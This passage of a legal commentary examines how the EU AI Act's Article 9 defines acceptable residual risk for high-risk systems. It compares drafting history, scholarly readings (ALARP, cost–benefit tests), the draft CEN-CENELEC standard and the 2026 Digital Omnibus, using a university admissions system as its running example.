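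Two of Parliament's amendments would have made it easier to see when a provider had given little weight to possible harm. Amendment 262 required providers to document significant decisions, and Amendment 268 required them to give the organisation using the system "the reasoned judgements made" about residual risk. The article does not discuss Amendment 268, although that amendment supports the authors' argument for openness better than most of the wording they quote. But with a university admissions system, the explanation would have gone to the university and not to the rejected applicant.

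Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that AFAP's strict wording signals that the regulator "will not tolerate cowboys" and might discourage firms from cutting corners. They think this advantage is outweighed because the rule is not taken literally in practice. This is plausible, but they have no evidence on whether strict wording changes how firms behave. ALARP would send some of the same signal if businesses had to prove, as they do in Britain, that a precaution was not worth taking.

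Fraser and Bello y Villarino welcome the Commission's request that standards bodies include civil society and find expertise in fundamental rights. However, they cite research by Galvagna for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, on the barriers to taking part. Civil society groups lack money and status in the standards organisations, and eligibility rules exclude many of them. Galvagna recommends funding for participants and for a central hub to support them.

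The standards bodies would have had some influence over the AI Office too. In the European Parliament's draft, the Office was an independent EU body that would have helped firms and authorities develop "common criteria" for the Act's concepts, which could have included acceptable risk. Its advisory forum had to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, but the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC had permanent seats there, while other members served limited terms. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency would have sat on the management board without a vote. The Council of the EU (2022) had already resisted common specifications, rewriting the relevant article in a compromise draft to limit the Commission's discretion to adopt them.

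### Whether acceptable risk makes AI trustworthy

Fraser and Bello y Villarino judge the drafts by how well they serve the Act's two goals, proportionate regulation and trustworthy AI. Like the Commission, they assume that trustworthy AI depends on acceptable risk. In a summary of the article, Fraser writes that the rules on acceptability determine how "trustworthy" AI systems really are.

Laux and colleagues had criticized that assumption in February 2023, in a paper the article does not cite. They argue that the Commission's draft treated "trustworthy" as if it meant "has acceptable risks", and then left experts, mostly the developers, to decide what was acceptable. In their view, no assessment before sale can establish that a system is trustworthy. They say an institution has to earn that description over time, through controls, communication and ways for people to hold it to account.

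They also distinguish trustworthiness from trust. People may distrust a trustworthy system or trust an untrustworthy one. A developer could win trust by announcing that a human checks every decision, even if the human changes almost nothing.

Laux and colleagues searched two research databases to find out what makes people trust AI in public services. They found 541 papers and narrowed them to 71, of which 33 were empirical. The results were inconsistent, and none of the empirical studies had EU citizens as participants. The review therefore shows only that the Commission had little basis for expecting the Act to win public trust, not that the Act would fail to do so. It also covers only the public sector, so it is more relevant to a state university's admissions office than to a private employer. The distinction between trust and trustworthiness does not depend on the review and applies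 to both.

This distinction complicates two of Fraser and Bello y Villarino's arguments. They expect open reasoning about costs and benefits to promote trust, but openness can also reduce it. Laux and colleagues cite annual reports to the British Parliament on animal experiments, which were meant to reassure the public but seem to have increased mistrust of scientists. Similarly, a provider that published the cost it assigned to a wrongful rejection might well be trusted less than one that kept the figure secret, even though it would deserve more trust.

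Consulting the public also may not produce sound judgements about rights. In one study that Laux and colleagues review, people minded more when an algorithm failed to predict a crime than when it wrongly predicted one. Many systems of criminal law have the opposite priority, which is to avoid punishing the innocent. Affected groups can tell a regulator what a harm is like and how much it matters to them, but someone still has to protect the people whom a majority would sacrifice.

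Both papers argue that developers should not define acceptable risk alone, but they propose different remedies. Fraser and Bello y Villarino focus on who sets the criterion, while Laux and colleagues are more concerned with who checks the result. Laux and colleagues call for impartial outside reviewers. They warn that even the draft's independent assessors would have a reason to be lenient, because developers could choose among them and would pay their fees. Fraser and Bello y Villarino do not ask for more outside assessment. Without it, the admissions developer could follow excellent guidance on paper, undercount its wrongful rejections, and certify its own system as acceptable.

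## What the adopted Act says, and how it has been read since 2024

The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and the residual-risk rule is now Article 9(5). The text, reproduced on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's AI Act Explorer website, borrows from both the Council's draft and Parliament's. Fraser and Bello y Villarino got most of what they wanted on which risks a provider must look for, but much less on how to decide that the remaining risk is low enough.

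### The adopted Article 9 and the authors' requests

Article 9(2)(a) covers "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", as Parliament had proposed. The adopted Act dropped the Council's wording, which covered only the most likely risks, so the developer of the admissions system can't ignore a serious failure just because it is unlikely.

The adopted Act kept the Council's other limit, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino had criticised. Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. Read literally, this excludes the risks that are hardest to reduce from the acceptability judgement. The limit may matter less than it seems, because a warning to the university is technical information, and a provider can reduce most risks at least slightly by warning about them.

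Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk be "judged to be acceptable". It omits the word "reasonably", which appeared in Parliament's version. When choosing measures, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The later steps largely follow the 2021 draft, though the Act now calls the organisation using the system the deployer.

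| What the authors wanted | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| Reasonableness as a limit on which risks to manage | Adopted, in Article 9(2)(a) and 9(3) |
| Reasonableness in the acceptability criterion | Not adopted |
| "As far as technically feasible", or else ALARP, in place of AFAP | "Technically feasible" adopted, for design measures |
| Weighing against the system's benefits | Not adopted |
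| More weight for risk than for cost, and precaution in case of doubt | Not in Article 9 |
| A say for affected groups on acceptability | Not in Article 9 |
| Guidance from a public body | Possible, through Commission guidelines or common specifications |

Parliament had voted for "technically feasible" and "reasonably foreseeable" two months before the article was published, so the article does not seem to have caused these changes.

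The adopted Act also omits Parliament's proposed requirement that providers give deployers their "reasoned judgements" about residual risk. The university will receive instructions and warnings, but Article 9 does not entitle it to the provider's reasons for thinking 400 wrongful rejections acceptable.

Two smaller changes from the 2021 draft could matter in a dispute. The draft covered "any" residual risk from each hazard, whereas the Act covers the "relevant" residual risk, which may let providers disregard trivial risks. The sentence on acceptability also no longer mentions foreseeable misuse, and refers instead to measures against the risks in Article 9(2)(a), which concerns only the intended purpose. The design duty still extends to misuse, because it covers all the risks the provider has evaluated under paragraph 2. But a provider could now argue that the acceptability judgement excludes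 misuse such as overworked staff rejecting everyone below a cut-off score without reading the files.

Replacing AFAP with "technically feasible" changes little if a regulator reads the new phrase literally. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had relied on Parliament's other changes to soften that phrase. The adopted Act omits most of Parliament's changes to the acceptability rule, so a provider now has less support for a lenient reading.

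Some web pages still present the 2021 wording as current law. *Residual risk thresholds*, a compliance guide from Standard Intelligence, cites Article 9(4) for a duty to reduce risks "as far as possible", but in the adopted Act that paragraph concerns the combined effect of the requirements for high-risk systems. The AI Act Explorer also displays a machine-written summary with the phrase "as much as possible" just above the correct text.

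### Whether a system's benefits count

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, criticises the Act for lacking a risk–benefit analysis. Ebers argues that people take risks to gain something, so a law that covers only harms gives no basis for deciding which risks are worth accepting. Ebers acknowledges support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe.

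Ebers gives the example of a medical AI system whose reasoning nobody can fully explain, but which may be more accurate than a transparent one. Under medical device law, the manufacturer can defend the opacity by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks. The AI Act also applies to the device, and Ebers thinks it is unclear whether the same defence works there.

Ebers calls it "unclear" whether the Act rules out risk–benefit analysis, so other scholars overstate the claim when they cite Ebers as saying that it does. Ebers argues that the Commission, standards bodies and courts should consider benefits when they apply the Act. The argument relies on the EU's general principle of proportionality and on the Act's description of its approach as proportionate.

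Article 7(2)(j), which Ebers cites, makes this harder. It requires the Commission to consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits before adding to the list of high-risk uses. The legislators therefore mentioned benefits in Article 7 but left them out of Article 9, after Parliament had formally proposed a reference to them there. This omission is better evidence of intention than the Commission's unexplained failure to copy the medical device definition in 2021, but it is not conclusive, since negotiators sometimes drop words they consider unnecessary.

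Ebers also argues that risks come in degrees, whereas an action either violates a fundamental right or does not, and that an average across the population can hide a severe injustice to one person. If so, no saving for universities could make unlawful discrimination acceptable. The provider could weigh benefits only against errors that violate nobody's rights, and for an admissions system those may be the less important errors.

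### The ALARP reading

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (European Journal of Risk Regulation, 2026), Teichmann argues that Article 9(5) already contains the British workplace standard. On this reading, providers must reduce risk until going further would be "grossly disproportionate to the benefits".

Teichmann matches the Act's tiers to the zones that safety engineers use with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Banned systems are in the intolerable zone, high-risk systems are in the zone where a business may run a risk only after reducing it that far, and minimal-risk systems are broadly acceptable. A high-risk system that remains unacceptable despite state-of-the-art precautions should not go into use.

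The comparison is helpful, but it does not show that the Act adopted ALARP. Article 9 never mentions gross disproportion, and the study that Teichmann cites for the test concerns investment risk. The wording also fits badly, because the English Court of Appeal held in the Edwards case that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible", and "technically feasible" seems closer to "physically possible". Teichmann's reading works better as a proposal for applying an unclear rule. It has the practical advantage of giving providers a point at which they can stop reducing risk, while still making them spend more on safety than a plain cost–benefit comparison would.

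Teichmann adds a legal limit that is useful for the admissions case. Remaining bias that produces systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination. A provider could not avoid that conclusion by giving little weight to each wrongful rejection. The limit does not help an applicant whom the system rejects through an ordinary error, such as misreading a grade.

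### Göhsl's two-step test

Göhsl's *Risk Management under the AI Act* (2025) builds on Fraser and Bello y Villarino but arrives at a more lenient rule. Göhsl argues that the legislators abandoned AFAP without choosing a replacement. In this view, "technically feasible" only confirms that providers should build safety into the design, so the standard has to come from the word "acceptable".

Göhsl also argues from the Act's purposes, which include support for innovation (Article 1). Göhsl says a stricter rule would make providers take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent, and concludes that only a cost–benefit approach reconciles the Act's aims.

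Both parts of this argument are open to doubt. The phrase "in as far as technically feasible" describes how much a provider must do, so it is odd to read it as describing only where to begin. ALARP would also leave room for innovation, since it excuses providers from precautions whose cost is far out of proportion to the risk. The Act's purposes are a good reason to reject unlimited spending, but they do not show that a provider may stop as soon as a precaution costs slightly more than it saves.

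The proposed test has two steps:

1. The provider keeps adding precautions while their marginal cost is below their marginal benefit. This means comparing the cost of each further precaution with the further harm it prevents. If the precaution makes the system less useful, the loss counts as a cost.
2. The provider weighs the risk that remains against the usefulness of the whole system.

For a single measure, the first step can be written as C + U < H, where C is the measure's cost, U is the usefulness lost and H is the expected harm removed. If the inequality holds, the provider must take the measure. ALARP would instead compare C with k × H, where k is the disproportion factor.

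In the earlier admissions example, Göhsl's first step gives the same results as a plain cost–benefit comparison. It does not require the human check of borderline cases, but ALARP with a factor of 3 does. If each wrongful rejection is valued at €1,000, the choice between the two tests determines whether 100 applicants a year are wrongly rejected.

After the first step, €200,000 of yearly harm remains. The system's benefits are €2 million, so it would probably pass the second step as well. A system with the same errors but benefits of only €150,000 would probably fail, even though its provider had taken every precaution worth its cost.

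The second step can also favour the provider. Göhsl would allow a very useful system a slightly higher residual risk than a less useful one, and compares medical devices with recreational boats, both of which can contain high-risk AI. This makes sense when the patient who bears the risk also receives the benefit, but it is harder to defend in admissions, where the benefit and the harm fall on different people.

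Göhsl's test is less precautionary than ALARP even when the harm is severe. Under ALARP, the greater the danger, the more the cost of reducing a risk may outweigh the risk itself, but Göhsl's first step always compares the two one to one. Göhsl also says providers need not necessarily spend more to search for serious risks than for minor ones, because only the cost and effectiveness of the search matter. This is strange even in economic terms, since discovering a serious risk is usually worth more than discovering a minor one.

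Göhsl keeps Fraser and Bello y Villarino's analogy with negligence law, but does not adopt the extra weight they give to risk or their rule of precaution in case of doubt.

### Numbers, reasons and review by courts

Göhsl accepts that providers can't quantify every risk. Data may be missing, and reducing one risk can increase another. To find out whether the admissions system disadvantages an ethnic minority, for example, the developer may have to collect more sensitive personal data, which creates a risk to privacy.

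Göhsl therefore proposes combining measurement with written reasons. The provider would measure each measurable risk in several ways it had chosen beforehand, and explain any conflicts between the results. It would describe the risks it could not measure, using tools such as checklists and risk matrices. The company's leadership would then make the final decision and record its reasons.

For the admissions system, this might mean reporting the overall error rate alongside separate rates for foreign applicants, small schools and ethnic groups. That would make it harder for a developer to publish only the flattering figure, a practice Göhsl calls "metrics shopping". Article 9(8) already requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but providers choose both.

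Göhsl's most disputable proposal concerns what happens after something goes wrong. Psychologists have found that people who know an event happened tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand (hindsight bias) and to judge a decision by its result (outcome bias). A court that knows the admissions system rejected hundreds of qualified people may therefore conclude too quickly that the provider should have foreseen it. Göhsl fears that such rulings would lead providers to abandon useful systems.

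Göhsl proposes a remedy based on the business judgment rule in company law. Under this rule, courts do not punish directors for a decision that turned out badly if the directors acted in good faith and on sufficient information. Göhsl wants courts and regulators to review risk decisions in a similar way. They would examine the provider's documentation, internal organisation and reasons for choosing particular metrics, but would not judge it by the outcome.

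Göhsl acknowledges that the business judgment rule wasn't designed for duties that protect outsiders, but replies that the problem of hindsight is the same. This answers only part of the objection. Shareholders choose to invest and share in the profits from risky decisions, while applicants don't choose the admissions software and gain little from its maker's success. Company law also usually withholds the rule's protection from directors with a conflict of interest. A provider deciding how much of its own money to spend on protecting strangers always has such a conflict, even if it chooses its metrics honestly.

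Reviewing the process still has some value, because a court can check whether a provider looked for evidence more easily than it can recalculate the risk. But a provider can carefully document its justification for a bad threshold. Outcomes also matter under the Act, because Article 9(2)(c) requires providers to evaluate risks that emerge from data collected after the system goes on sale. If there is an unexpected run of wrongful rejections, the provider must reassess the risk, even though the rejections may not prove that the original decision was unreasonable.

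### The draft risk-management standard

Göhsl expected technical standards to offer little help with acceptable levels of risk, and the current draft standard supports that prediction. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) comes from JTC 21, the two standards bodies' joint committee on AI. It tells providers to set objective acceptability criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Separate clauses cover the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk.

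iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page with part of the draft, includes its definition of acceptable risk. This repeats the formula from ISO/IEC Guide 51 about the "current values of society", so it gives the admissions developer no new help.

The draft is clearer about the "state of the art", which Article 8 of the adopted Act requires providers to take into account. A note in the draft equates the term with what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology". Fraser and Bello y Villarino had wondered whether it meant the best available precautions or the usual ones. The note's wording is closer to the second meaning, which makes their worry about industry setting its own limit more pressing.

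The draft gives affected people a larger role than Article 9 does. Its definition of consultation includes engaging with them, and a note describes consultation as "useful" when providers define acceptability criteria. Advocacy groups and other representatives can speak for them. This is closer to what Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted, although the note does not require consultation.

The draft also treats interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person never learns of the interference or suffers no material loss. An applicant whom the system treats unfairly but who gets a place anyway could therefore still count as harmed. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. An annex discusses criteria for deciding when an interference with rights is acceptable, but it is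 informative, meaning that following it is optional.

The standard is late. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up its standards work for the AI Act (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the committee finished the draft in December and sent it, with a revised scope, to the Commission before the public enquiry.

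The enquiry began in May 2026. The German standards body, DIN, accepted comments on the draft until 11 November, according to its page *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date, and the text can still change.

A published standard will give providers a presumption of compliance only if the European Commission references it in the Official Journal. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will first check whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that a related standard, EN 18286, has already passed both steps and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. As of December 2026, prEN 18228 remains a draft. If the Commission references it, a provider could gain the presumption by following the prescribed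 process while setting its own level of acceptable risk.

### The Digital Omnibus

Late standards helped to delay the Act's high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists them among the reasons why compliance had become harder than expected. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including university admissions, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, it moved them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Providers therefore do not yet have to comply with Article 9(5), and courts have had no occasion to enforce it.

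The amendment's opening recitals commit to preserving the existing level of protection and contain no new acceptability criterion. However, a new ban covers AI systems that foreseeably generate non-consensual intimate images, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently less likely. A strict regulator could cite this as further evidence that EU legislators write "reasonable" into a duty when they want it there.

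Another change lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where EU product law already provides equivalent protection, which could eventually give some products a different rule on residual risk. Medical devices were on the relevant list in the 2024 Act. If the Commission used this power to set aside Article 9(5) for them, their manufacturers could rely on the express risk–benefit comparison in medical device law. The admissions developer would not have this option, because its system falls under the Act through Annex III.
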